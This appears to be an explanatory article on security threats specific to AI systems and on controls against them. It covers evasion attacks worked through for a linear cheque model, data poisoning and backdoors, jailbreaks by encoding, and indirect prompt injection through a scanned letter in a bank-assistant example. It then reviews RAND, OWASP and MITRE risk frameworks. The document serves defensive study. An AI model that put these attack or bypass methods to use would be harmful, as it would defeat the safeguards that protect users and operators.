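# Cybersecurity threats specific to AI systems, and the controls proposed against them

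## What makes a security threat specific to machine learning

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems containing a machine-learning model. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model turns an input into an output. The term AI system covers the model and the ordinary software, data stores, tools and people around it. An attacker can target an AI system like any other, with a stolen password or a flaw in a web server, but the model also creates new points of attack in its inputs, its outputs and the data used to train it.

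Researchers call the study of these openings adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace its early demonstrations to 2004, when two groups showed how to defeat the simple classifiers then common in spam filters. The first known attack through training data followed in 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and researchers have since published many thousands of papers. Their report, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 100-2, treats predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

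Security specialists usually use three terms to describe what an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people learn information, integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intend, and availability means that they work when someone needs them. All three apply to machine learning, but integrity has a slightly broader meaning there, because a model that gives the answer an attacker chose has lost integrity even if nobody has touched its files. Availability attacks include inputs that make a model use far more computation than normal. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "privacy" where older taxonomies use "confidentiality". For generative systems, they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, in which a user tries to get past the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

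### What there is to attack

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that drafts answers to customers' letters. The bank first collects old letters and its staff's replies, and buys more text from a supplier. Its engineers divide this material into training data, which the model learns from; validation data, which they use to compare versions and choose settings; and test data, which they hold back to measure how well the final model performs. A thief who copies any of these sets gets customers' letters. Someone who alters the test data without being noticed can make a bad model appear to perform well.

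Training then turns the data into weights. The bank may have started from a model that another company trained, in which case it has also taken in whatever that company's data contained. The weights are worth stealing because they cost a lot to produce and because an attacker can use them to test attacks in private. The engineers also produce records of their experiments and a list of hyperparameters (settings such as how strongly each example moves the weights), both of which help a competitor or an attacker rebuild the model.

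Once the assistant is in use, the bank has more assets to protect. The bank writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software puts before every customer's letter. The software also searches the bank's files for passages relevant to the letter and adds them to the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The customer's letter is confidential too. The output also needs protection because other software may display it or act on it, so an attacker who can steer the output may reach that software.

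The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* lists twelve assets of this kind, including the model's intended behaviour and any data or models from outside. The AI Exchange is the AI handbook of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes free security guidance. In ordinary software work, programmers usually test with invented customer records. People who train a model often need real ones, so the development environment, traditionally less guarded than the live system, now holds some of the company's most sensitive data.

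### A working test

A threat is specific to machine learning if it works through what the model learned or how it processes its input, even when all the code runs as written. Classifying threats by method in this way is more useful than classifying them by the asset they target. Someone who copies training data from an unlocked server has stolen something that only AI developers have, but the same method would have worked on any file.

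A security threat is specific to machine learning if it can succeed while the surrounding software works as designed. An ordinary break-in does not meet this test, but membership inference does. In membership inference, an attacker feeds a person's record to the model and uses the confidence of its response to infer whether the record was in the training data. The attack requires no server malfunction or failure of access controls. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to make the model behave as the attacker wants, also meets the test because the training program runs correctly on bad data. So does prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text that it should have treated as data.

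Real attacks often combine methods. An intruder might use ordinary hacking to break into the training database, insert poisoned examples, and months later send the deployed model an input that triggers the planted behaviour. The test and the defences apply to each step separately. Better passwords might have prevented the break-in, but they can't fix a model that has already learned from the poisoned examples.

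Vassilev and colleagues draw nearly the same boundary as this test. They cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional taxonomies. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* classifies threats by the asset they target, so any threat to training data or weights counts as AI-specific, including the unlocked server. A security manager with a budget to divide will probably prefer the wider definition, since she has to protect the weights from every kind of theft, but the narrower one better shows where familiar tools are not enough.

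### Three attack surfaces

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can interact with a system. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three for AI. Input attacks use the running model as any user does, by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Development-time attacks happen while the developer gathers data and trains or buys a model, and they include attacks on suppliers. Conventional runtime attacks target the live system through a route other than the model's input, for example by breaking into the machine that stores the weights.

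The same loss can come through several attack surfaces. A thief could copy the weights of a bank's model from an engineer's computer, an intruder could take them from the live server, or a customer could ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. Each route needs its own control, because blocking two of them leaves the third open.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along more dimensions: the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. Their attack classes fit the three surfaces fairly well.

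| Attack surface | What the attacker does | Classes in Vassilev and colleagues | Specific to machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sends inputs and reads outputs, or plants text that the system will later retrieve | Evasion, model extraction, membership inference, training-data extraction, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection | Yes |
| Development-time | Alters or steals data, code or models before release | Data poisoning, model poisoning, backdoors | Poisoning yes, theft no |
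| Conventional runtime | Breaks into the servers and storage around the live model | Outside the taxonomy's scope | Not the break-in itself |

Backdoors are hard to classify by attack surface. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker typically has to plant the trigger in the training data and then show it to the finished model, so the attack involves two surfaces. A team that guards only the live system would see an input with an odd patch and have no reason to worry.

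The OWASP map shows a defender who in the organisation has to act, such as data engineers for one surface and the operators of the live service for another. The NIST scheme is more useful to a tester, who must state what the imagined attacker can do for a result to be meaningful. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, a black-box attacker can only send queries, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, but testers use it deliberately because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the others.

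### Evasion, worked through for a linear model

The test is easiest to see in evasion attacks, because a small example fits on one page. In these attacks, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it.

Take a model that looks at scanned signatures on cheques. Each scan has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model is linear, which means that it multiplies every pixel by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

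score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

The model marks a signature as forged if its score is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.5 or -0.5, and a forged cheque scores 3, so the model flags it.

The forger changes each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the way from black to white. He darkens pixels with a positive weight and lightens those with a negative weight, so each change lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 5, from 3 to −2, and the model accepts the cheque as genuine. A bank clerk who compared the two scans would probably see no difference.

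Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a dusty scanner moved each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.16 (0.005 times the square root of 1,000). The forger's change moves the score over thirty times as far, though no pixel moves any further. A model can therefore do well on its test data and still be vulnerable to an attacker, because the accidental variation in test data does not line up with the weights. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows. With 10,000 pixels and the same weights, the forger's change would shift the score by 50.

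Neural networks behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input, so the attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel's value would raise the model's error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early and widely used attack, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the error. Later methods take many steps and search for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues also describe physical versions, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

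The forger needs the signs of the weights for this, but keeping them secret gives limited protection. If he can see the model's score, he can change one pixel at a time and watch which way the score moves. If he sees only "forged" or "genuine", slower searches along the border between the two answers still work, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. He can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the bank's model. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models learn similar borders. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* includes controls that limit how often each user may query the model and reduce the detail in the confidence scores it returns. Both make the attacker's work harder, but they do little against someone who prepared the attack on a substitute and sends the bank a single cheque.

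#### Why there is nothing to patch

A programmer can usually fix a security flaw in an ordinary program by finding and correcting the code that does something its author did not intend. But the cheque model's code multiplies and adds correctly for both the unaltered cheque and the altered one, so a programmer who reviewed it line by line would find no mistake.

The weakness lies in the weights and is hard to fix with simple changes. Halving all the weights and the constant halves the forger's shift to 2.5, but it also halves the cheque's original score to 1.5, so the cheque still gets through. Using only the 100 most informative pixels would reduce the shift to 0.5, but the bank would lose whatever information the other 900 contain about real signatures. Adding a filter to detect altered cheques is also difficult. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods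 for detecting manipulated inputs and another team circumvented thirteen published defences. They also cite work showing that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

#### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, the best-known defence, the training program takes a batch of examples and searches for the small change to each one that would most mislead the current model. It keeps the correct labels and adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered examples right, then repeats the process with the updated model until training ends.

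In the linear case, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 can shift any score by up to 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a shift of 5 in this example. The attacker can't cause a misclassification only if a forged signature scores above 5 or a genuine one scores below −5. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that keep the two groups' scores far apart while keeping the sum small. The resulting classifier relies on pixels that strongly separate forged from genuine signatures and gives up many that separate them weakly.

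Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. One way to understand this loss is that those weak pixels did carry some information. The bank would stop more doctored cheques but misjudge more honest ones. Training also takes more computation. If the search for the worst change takes ten steps, each update of the weights needs roughly eleven runs through the network instead of the usual one. Using stronger attacks during training makes the model more resistant but requires still more computation. Adversarial training lowers the rate of successful attacks of the sort the bank trained against, but it doesn't prove that the model will resist them.

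Two other methods offer proofs, within limits. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer. The guarantee typically covers only some inputs, and this method also reduces accuracy. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a network's answer cannot change for inputs within a given range, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks. Cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

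How much a bank should spend on these defenses depends on who is attacking it, and the evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In the second half of 2020, during a wave of fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps. People wore masks, or held up deepfakes or pictures of someone else. A study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade it, without needing a gradient. Attackers do use evasion, but in these records the mathematically optimal kind, which adversarial training defends against best, is much rarer than the crude kind. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which covers the wider field, finds that conventional attacks on the AI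 part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical ones.

### RAND's 31 classes of vulnerability

A modern text generator has many learned components, where the cheque model has only one, and each may have its own version of the problem. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in such a system part by part in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, published by the US research institute RAND on 30 July 2026. They start with the training data, then cover tokenisation (the step that cuts text into numbered pieces), the layers of the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), and finally the interfaces through which users and documents reach the model.

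Classifying threats by vulnerability rather than by attack has practical value because many attacks can exploit the same vulnerability. Vassilev and colleagues list many tricks for getting a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, such as writing the request in Morse code, Pig Latin, a computer encoding or a little-used language. These four attacks, and the variants that will follow, exploit a single vulnerability, which is that the model's refusal training covered fewer forms of text than its general training did.

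Alhajjar and colleagues identify 31 classes of vulnerability. They find that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws because they arise from the statistics of learning, the make-up of the data or compromises in what training optimises, rather than from a single coding error. Many are only partly patchable. Developers can reduce them with safeguards in the system's design, checks on where data came from and continuous monitoring, but a software update will not remove them, and they can persist from one version of a model to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues acknowledge that conventional computing also has some architectural weaknesses that are hard to remove. Such weaknesses make up a larger share of the vulnerabilities in machine learning, and they are harder to diagnose, because a weakness that appears in only some of a model's responses is harder to find and describe than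 a faulty line of code. The researchers therefore want security tests to be run many times under varied conditions, since a single failed attack proves little about a system that may respond differently to the next attempt.

They also rank the components, and rate vulnerabilities in training data as the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unverified data can plant a lasting weakness that carries over into every product built on the model. They identify three user-facing parts as major points of exposure: the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), document retrieval, and the boundary between the owner's instructions and everyone else's text. Their first recommendation is to spend on these areas first.

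The 31 classes are probably more durable than the ranking. Ranking risks requires knowing how often each attack happens and how much damage it does, and there is little data on many attacks on models because they have appeared mainly in research. Any such ranking must therefore rely on expert judgement. Experts who have a hostile state in mind will rank poisoned training data high, while those thinking of a fraudster may put the chat window first, and there is no incident record that could be used to settle the disagreement. Ranking the components also doesn't show how much riskier the first is than the second. And a general ranking may not suit a particular organisation. For example, a bank that rents a finished model over the internet has no control over its training data, but can do far more about the documents it feeds to the model.

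Counting published flaws would avoid the reliance on judgement, but such counts include few cases of poisoned data. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of vulnerabilities in the software supply chain of large language models, places 50.3% of them in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. The most common root cause, at 45.7%, is poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. These are largely ordinary programming faults, for which reporting channels exist. The scarcity of poisoned data in these counts is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

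Proposals to change the reporting channels are disputed. Software flaws are listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone who runs the software can learn about the flaws and fix them. Alhajjar and colleagues want clear criteria for including AI-specific weaknesses in such systems. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes models, argues that a model under attack is performing inference as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect malicious queries. On this view, any CVE entry should be for the application. The company compares the case to a database that correctly runs a harmful query that a poorly secured website let through.

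The comparison works well for attacks that need thousands of queries, since an application can count queries and cut them off, but it works poorly for the forged cheque. In that case the application receives a single scan from a customer entitled to send it, and the scan contains nothing that any known filter reliably detects. Every bank that uses the same weights has the same weakness, whatever software it has put around them. A catalogue that lists only applications would have no common entry where those banks could learn of it.

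## Assessing and treating the risks: RAND's AI security guide of 2026

Developers can't patch most of a model's weaknesses, so an organisation that uses one has to decide which weaknesses matter to it, what to do about them and how much danger to accept. Security managers make these decisions through risk management, a cycle of steps much older than machine learning. A threat is something an attacker might do, and a risk combines its likelihood of success with the harm it would cause. Controls lower the likelihood or the harm. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and someone with authority has to accept it.

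A manager begins by setting the scope of the assessment. She lists the assets in scope, identifies the threats to them, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat. She then chooses how to treat each risk. She can reduce it with controls, avoid it by dropping the feature that creates it, transfer it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. She decides who is responsible for each control, verifies that the controls work, and monitors the system in use. When the system or the threats change, she repeats the process. Many organisations base their version of this process on ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risks of any kind.

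*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) applies this cycle to AI. RAND published the guide on 12 February 2026 with an online tool that suggests controls based on a user's answers about a system. The guide is for developers, security experts and policy professionals, and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks, legal advice or expert help. It builds on older sources listed in RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, including ISO 31000, NIST's catalogue of security controls, OWASP's guidance and ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

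### Scope, assets and threats

Suppose a bank wants to let customers ask questions about their own accounts. Mrs Okafor signs in and types, "Why did my mortgage payment go up?" The bank's software finds the relevant passages in her statements, loan agreement and the letters in her file, adds them to her question and sends everything to a language model. The bank rents this model, which it didn't train, and the provider runs it on its own computers.

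The bank first has to set the scope of the assessment. A workable scope includes the chat page, the software that fetches documents, the store that holds them, the connection to the provider and the provider's model, even though the bank can't inspect the model. Assessing only the chat page would miss the document store, while including every computer in the bank would make the assessment too large to complete. The assets in scope include the customers' documents and questions, the system prompt, the access keys for the provider's service and the assistant's ability to give correct answers.

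*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for securing systems that contain AI, divides a system into four parts: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the platform (the operating system and application software), the model and the data. The organisation must address every risk in at least one of them. This is a useful check against omissions, but the framework's definition of data covers only what is used for training and tuning. The bank would have to put its account documents under storage, where a reviewer might treat them as ordinary files and overlook their influence on the model's answers. OWASP handles this better by advising organisations to treat retrieved documents as if they were part of the training set, because an attacker can poison them too and the model can repeat their contents.

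RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) describes six attack vectors, following a taxonomy by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They are input manipulation, data poisoning, model tampering, inversion (working back from a model's outputs to the data behind them), data extraction and model extraction. RAND applies the same six to models for text, images, sound, sensor readings and biology, since an attacker can try each on any model that learns from data.

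OWASP narrows the list with questions about the particular system. If a supplier trains the model, the organisation's main task is to choose the supplier carefully and check that the model it receives is genuine. If untrusted text reaches the model along with the user's question, indirect prompt injection applies. If the input is confidential, the organisation needs to know what the supplier stores. The bank can answer these questions in an afternoon, and the answers rule out several threats. For instance, it has no training data of its own to lose. A team that started from a general list of attacks would probably spend time on threats that can't affect it.

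Three threats will serve for the rest of the example:

- A fraudster posts a letter that the bank scans into Mrs Okafor's file. It contains an instruction in tiny print, and the model obeys it when she next asks a question.
- Someone has poisoned the provider's training data, and the bank receives a model with a backdoor.
- A competitor asks the assistant thousands of questions and trains an imitation on the answers.

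### Scoring the threats

RAND rates the difficulty and consequence of each attack vector as low, moderate or high, with intermediate scores such as "moderate-high". A low-difficulty attack takes little skill or money and uses widely available tools. A moderate-difficulty attack requires technical expertise, some knowledge of the model, and either many queries or a lot of computation. A high-difficulty attack requires advanced skills, specialised tools, deep access (to the weights, for example) and a way around strong defences. The consequence is low if the attack exposes no data and does not change the model's behaviour, and moderate if it partially exposes data or causes temporary misbehaviour. High-consequence attacks include those that expose personal data, allow lasting misuse, breach regulations or cause a loss of control over the system.

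Posting a letter takes no technical skill, so the bank scores the first threat's difficulty as low. Its consequence is high because the assistant's first design has a flaw: the model decides which files to request, and the bank's software will open any customer's file. Poisoning the provider's model seems much harder, since the harmful examples have to get into the training data and still affect the finished model. The bank scores both the difficulty and the consequence of this threat as high, but should lower the difficulty score if experiments show that a few documents are enough.

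RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the third threat as low-moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. Someone who copies a model takes its owner's intellectual property and revenue. But most of that loss would fall on the provider, because the bank doesn't own the model, so the bank scores the consequence for itself as low.

Managers often turn such words into points so that they can multiply them. The bank chose the points below. It gives 3 for an easy attack and 1 for a difficult one, and 3 for a high consequence and 1 for a low one, with half points in between.

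| Threat | Difficulty | Likelihood points | Consequence points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an account document | Low | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Backdoor in the provider's model | High | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying the model through questions | Low-moderate | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

With RAND's general score for consequence, model extraction would have scored 7.5, well above the backdoor. The attack is the same in RAND's general case and the bank's, and the only difference is that the bank's model belongs to its provider. A bank that copied published scores into its own assessment would therefore spend money protecting the provider's model.

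The products look more exact than they are. If the bank gave a high consequence 10 points instead of 3, the three threats would score 30, 10 and 2.5. The backdoor, which almost tied with model extraction, would then score four times as high. The definitions of "low" and "high" don't show which scale is right. The injected letter comes first on both scales, so the bank can rely on that result, but it shouldn't base a decision on the gap between 3 and 2.5.

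Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to likelihood, because an easy attack that benefits nobody will be rare. OWASP recommends asking what an attacker could gain, and gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. Patients usually have no reason to fool it, but one who wanted compensation from a restaurant might paint his skin. An attack that works in a laboratory may also be useless in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI systems and found many infeasible to design and deploy because they required too much knowledge or an impractical route to the target. Their finding concerns image recognition in 2022 and is weak evidence about letters to a bank, but it shows why a score needs to be based on a particular attacker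 and system.

### Treatments and responsibility

The bank uses all four treatments. Its designers had wanted the assistant to make money transfers as well, but the bank avoids the risk of this by leaving the feature out. It uses controls to reduce the risk from injected letters. It transfers part of the risk of a backdoor to the provider, which must pay for certain losses under their contract. It accepts the risk of model extraction because an extraction would cost it little.

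Transferring risk to a provider has limits. A provider can compensate the bank for lost money, but Mrs Okafor will still blame the bank if a stranger reads her statements, and so may the regulator. OWASP holds the provider responsible for poisoned or confidential material in the training data, but advises the customer organisation to consider those risks anyway and to ask for assurance about them. The bank can check licences, warranties and contracts. It can also ask how the provider protects its interface and manages keys, how long it keeps customers' questions, what it logs and whether the model sends any input to third parties.

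Many controls need work from both companies. Kressel and colleagues call these hybrid controls and want the organisation to write down exactly which part each side carries out. With logging, for example, the provider can record when a question arrived and how the model answered, but only the bank knows which customer asked it and which documents its software attached. If each assumes the other keeps the useful record, investigators of a bad answer will find two incomplete logs.

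Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to divide. OWASP describes prevention as mostly the model supplier's work, while NVIDIA says the fault for attacks on a model lies with the application around it. For the bank, both are partly right. The provider can train the model to resist instructions in documents, but it can't stop the bank's software from opening the wrong customer's file. The bank should therefore expect the provider's work to reduce the number of successful attacks, and plan for those that still succeed.

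### RAND's controls and their ranking

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sets out baseline controls that every AI system should have, and further controls that adapt or extend them for each phase of the system's life. In the design phase, the organisation secures its algorithms, data, computing power and staff. In development it protects training and evaluation, and in deployment it protects the weights and interfaces. In the operate phase, it monitors the live system and checks its inputs. The guide sorts the controls into 15 families. Eleven of them, including access control, data provenance and logging, appear in all four phases because the same control takes a different form in each. For the bank, provenance in the design phase means a record of where the provider's model came from, and in the operate phase it means a record of who put each letter into a customer's file.

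Much of RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* consists of standard security measures that are not specific to AI. It lists 36 controls for the design phase, including multifactor authentication, guards, staff training and closed-circuit cameras with records kept for 90 days. Only a few concern machine learning itself, such as vetting data suppliers and checking a model's outputs for signs of poisoning.

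The bank's assistant belongs in the operate phase, under external products. For these, RAND provides a table of 28 controls, each with the threats it addresses. The threats come from BIML's taxonomy and three OWASP lists, which cover machine learning, language models and APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests). RAND ranks the controls by a weighted sum of these threats. The basic calculation looks like this:

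priority of a control = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here w is the weight of a threat, and m is 1 if the control addresses that threat and 0 if it doesn't. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the five highest-ranked controls for external products. The table below compares them with two other controls, with counts based on the full list of threats. In the last column, the bank repeats the calculation with its own three threats, weighted 9, 3 and 2.5.

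| Control | Threats matched by RAND | RAND's rank | Score for the bank's three threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs strictly | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Monitor and audit use of the model | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Protect interfaces with firewalls and separate networks | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Encrypt and restrict access keys | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Review changes to data, code and settings | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Define the model's role and limits | 3 | Below 5 | 9 |
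| Restrict the model's access to internal services | 5 | Below 5 | 0 |

The bank still needs firewalls and access keys despite their zeros, because they protect against conventional break-ins, which it left out of its three threats. The zeros show how much the result depends on the list of threats. Of the 11 threats listed beside input validation, seven come from OWASP's list for APIs and would also apply to a banking website with no model in it.

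#### Why breadth is a poor measure

RAND's formula for ranking controls doesn't account for how well each control works. A filter that stops 1% of prompt injections gets the same credit as one that stops 99%. A control that applies to many threats can therefore rank first even if it stops none of them. RAND's weights don't seem to change the rankings much. In both of its operate tables, for internal and for external products, counting the threats beside each control gives the same top five, apart from ties. Monitoring leads the internal table with 19 threats, including all ten on the API list, but it only detects attacks, and someone has to respond before it prevents any harm.

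The lists also overlap. A malicious instruction in a letter counts as "prompt injection" on OWASP's list for language models and as "input manipulation" on its list for machine learning. If RAND has matched a control to both entries, that control gets credit twice for the same attack.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for the bank. In the bank's first design, the model can request any customer's file, and the obvious remedy is to restrict its access. RAND matches that control to threats such as excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task needs) but not to prompt injection, so a manager who searched the table for controls against prompt injection would miss it. RAND also includes the restriction in its baseline for internal tools but not in the one for external products. OWASP's table of threats and controls is better because it lists measures that limit the effects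 of unwanted behaviour beside every form of prompt injection.

There is a similar gap for model extraction. RAND says query limits make copying a model harder, but its table for external products matches them only to overuse and service failure, not to model theft. OWASP lists them under model theft as well. These gaps are easy to repair, and RAND calls the ranking a starting point because each organisation faces different threats and already has different controls. Users still need to read the whole table, since the top five controls may not include the one that matters most.

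The bank could improve the formula by replacing each m, which can only be 0 or 1, with its own estimate of the share of the risk that the control removes. It would also estimate this for restricted access, which RAND doesn't match to prompt injection. If it guessed that input validation would remove 30% of the risk from injected letters and restricted access 80%, the two controls would score 2.7 and 7.2 for that threat, which would reverse their order. These guesses could be disputed, but so could the original formula's unstated assumption that every control works equally well.

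#### An outdated list

RAND's tables also use the 2023 numbering of OWASP's ten main risks for language models, which OWASP has replaced with a 2025 edition. LLM07 means insecure plugin design in RAND's tables but system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. 0DIN, a programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws in AI models, uses the new number for system prompt leakage. If the bank copied "LLM07" from RAND into a register based on the current list, its engineers would look for system prompt leakage instead of insecure plugin design.

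The list's content has changed too, so renumbering alone won't update the tables. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for testing security products, uses the 2025 edition and describes it as covering risks from document retrieval and autonomous action, both of which matter for an assistant that reads files. The controls in RAND's tables are still sensible, but someone would have to match them to the new categories and recalculate the ranking.

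### Choosing controls and stating what remains

The bank starts with the control that its own calculation scored at zero. It changes the software so that the signed-in customer's identity determines which files it can open, whatever the model requests. OWASP gives the same advice for systems that can act on their own: "Don't give GenAI direct access control." The bank then takes six more controls from RAND's table for external products:

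- Input validation, which here means scanning new letters for tiny or invisible text.
- Checks on outputs with ordinary code, which compares every account number and telephone number in an answer with the bank's own records.
- A check that no answer contains another customer's personal details.
- Monitoring of questions and answers, with a named team that responds to alerts.
- Review of every change, including a new version of the provider's model.
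- A limit on each customer's requests, which protects the service from overuse and also slows down anyone who is copying the model.

The access rule comes first because it limits the damage from letters the scan misses. Suppose fraudsters send 200 such letters a year and the scan catches 90% of them, so twenty reach the model. In the first design, any one of those could have exposed the files of all 400,000 customers. With the new rule, each can affect only the customer whose file contains it. Fraudsters can also reword their letters until they pass the scan, so the 90% will probably fall over time, but the software still won't open another customer's file, whatever the letter says.

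The bank can now record its residual risk. An instruction in a letter may still cause the assistant to give one customer a false answer about her own account, such as that the bank has waived a fee. The bank lowers the consequence from high to moderate and the likelihood by a point, so their product falls from 9 to 4. The backdoor remains possible and tests may not reveal it, but a backdoored model could not open any more files than a sound one. The risk of model extraction is almost unchanged. The head of retail banking signs the statement because she is responsible for the service and can withdraw it.

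Kressel and colleagues make this step easier because their tables describe the residual risk for each threat, and RAND's do not. For model poisoning, they warn that there are so many entry points, not all of them known, that an attack may escape even careful monitoring and testing. For several other threats, they note that access controls do not stop an insider with legitimate access. The bank can use these descriptions as a first draft and replace the general terms with its own systems and customers.

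In the next step, verification, the bank's testers put harmless instructions into letters and ask the assistant ordinary questions about them. They repeat this many times because the assistant's responses vary. They also try to make the software open another customer's file, and a single success shows that the rule has failed. RAND recommends security assessments both before and after deployment, since a system may change after it passes.

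The results go into a risk register, which lists each risk's severity, treatment, owner and status. OWASP's version of the cycle has ten steps. After the choice of treatment and the first reports to managers, five steps cover arranging responsibility, checking what suppliers are responsible for, selecting controls, accepting the residual risk and managing the controls. The tenth step repeats the assessment continuously. The bank should reassess its risks at once after some events, such as a change of model by the provider or a proposal to let the assistant make transfers. That proposal would reverse the bank's decision to avoid the risk, and the current scores would no longer apply.

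### Extending the existing security programme

The bank already has a security department, so it must decide whether AI needs a separate programme. OWASP argues that it doesn't, because an AI system is an IT system. OWASP recommends adding AI's assets, threats and controls to the organisation's existing security practices, and bringing data scientists into the process its programmers already follow. Some controls, such as encryption of the document store, carry over unchanged. Others need adapting. For instance, the bank already monitors its website for suspicious traffic, but would have to learn which patterns of questions suggest that someone is copying a model. A smaller number of controls are new, including techniques that separate the owner's instructions from text the system has retrieved.

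Cost is one reason to extend existing security processes. OWASP points out that organisations can add AI to their existing policies, risk analyses and inventories of the services they use. The bank's example suggests another reason, since its most important control is an ordinary rule about who may open which file, and the people who run the document store would have to enforce it. A separate AI security team might have spent months testing the model without learning how the store grants permission.

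SAFE-AI takes the same approach within a more formal system. US federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, whose seven steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Kressel and colleagues mainly change the prepare, select and assess steps. They add to four of the 18 tasks in the prepare step. Agencies should name AI specialists, reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate, use SAFE-AI in their organisation-wide risk assessment and review the controls that their systems share. For the select step, they identify 100 controls in NIST's existing catalogue that AI may affect. To prevent the loss of a model, for example, they point to established controls on access, minimum privileges and unnecessary functions. For the assess step, they supply questions that assessors can put to a system's owners.

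An agency can adopt these additions without retraining everyone or creating a new form of approval. NIST had not revised its catalogue for AI when MITRE published SAFE-AI in April 2025. NIST's later drafts of a Cyber AI Profile and control overlays are meant to fill that gap. RAND's guide requires less of an organisation and would suit one with no such framework, but it leaves more of the work of assigning and checking controls to the user.

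Extension can fail if assessors examine AI systems the same way they examine conventional ones. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who rely on criteria from conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports the same problem and links it to a change in attackers' aims. An attacker may want only to change what the model produces, rather than gain higher privileges or move through a network. A conventional assessor might check the bank's passwords, software updates and firewalls, find them in order, and approve the first design, even though one letter could open every file.

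Existing rules can also miss an asset that has become sensitive. Suppose the bank later tunes its own model on customers' letters. Kressel and colleagues argue that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat it as sensitive too, because someone may be able to extract the information with the right questions. The bank's scanning software looks for names and account numbers and would find none in a file of weights, so an engineer could copy the file to a less secure test computer without setting off an alarm. The bank already has a rule against moving confidential data to such machines. It needs to extend that rule to tuned models, and someone who understands training has to tell the security department that the rule should cover them.

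## Instructions hidden in the input: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

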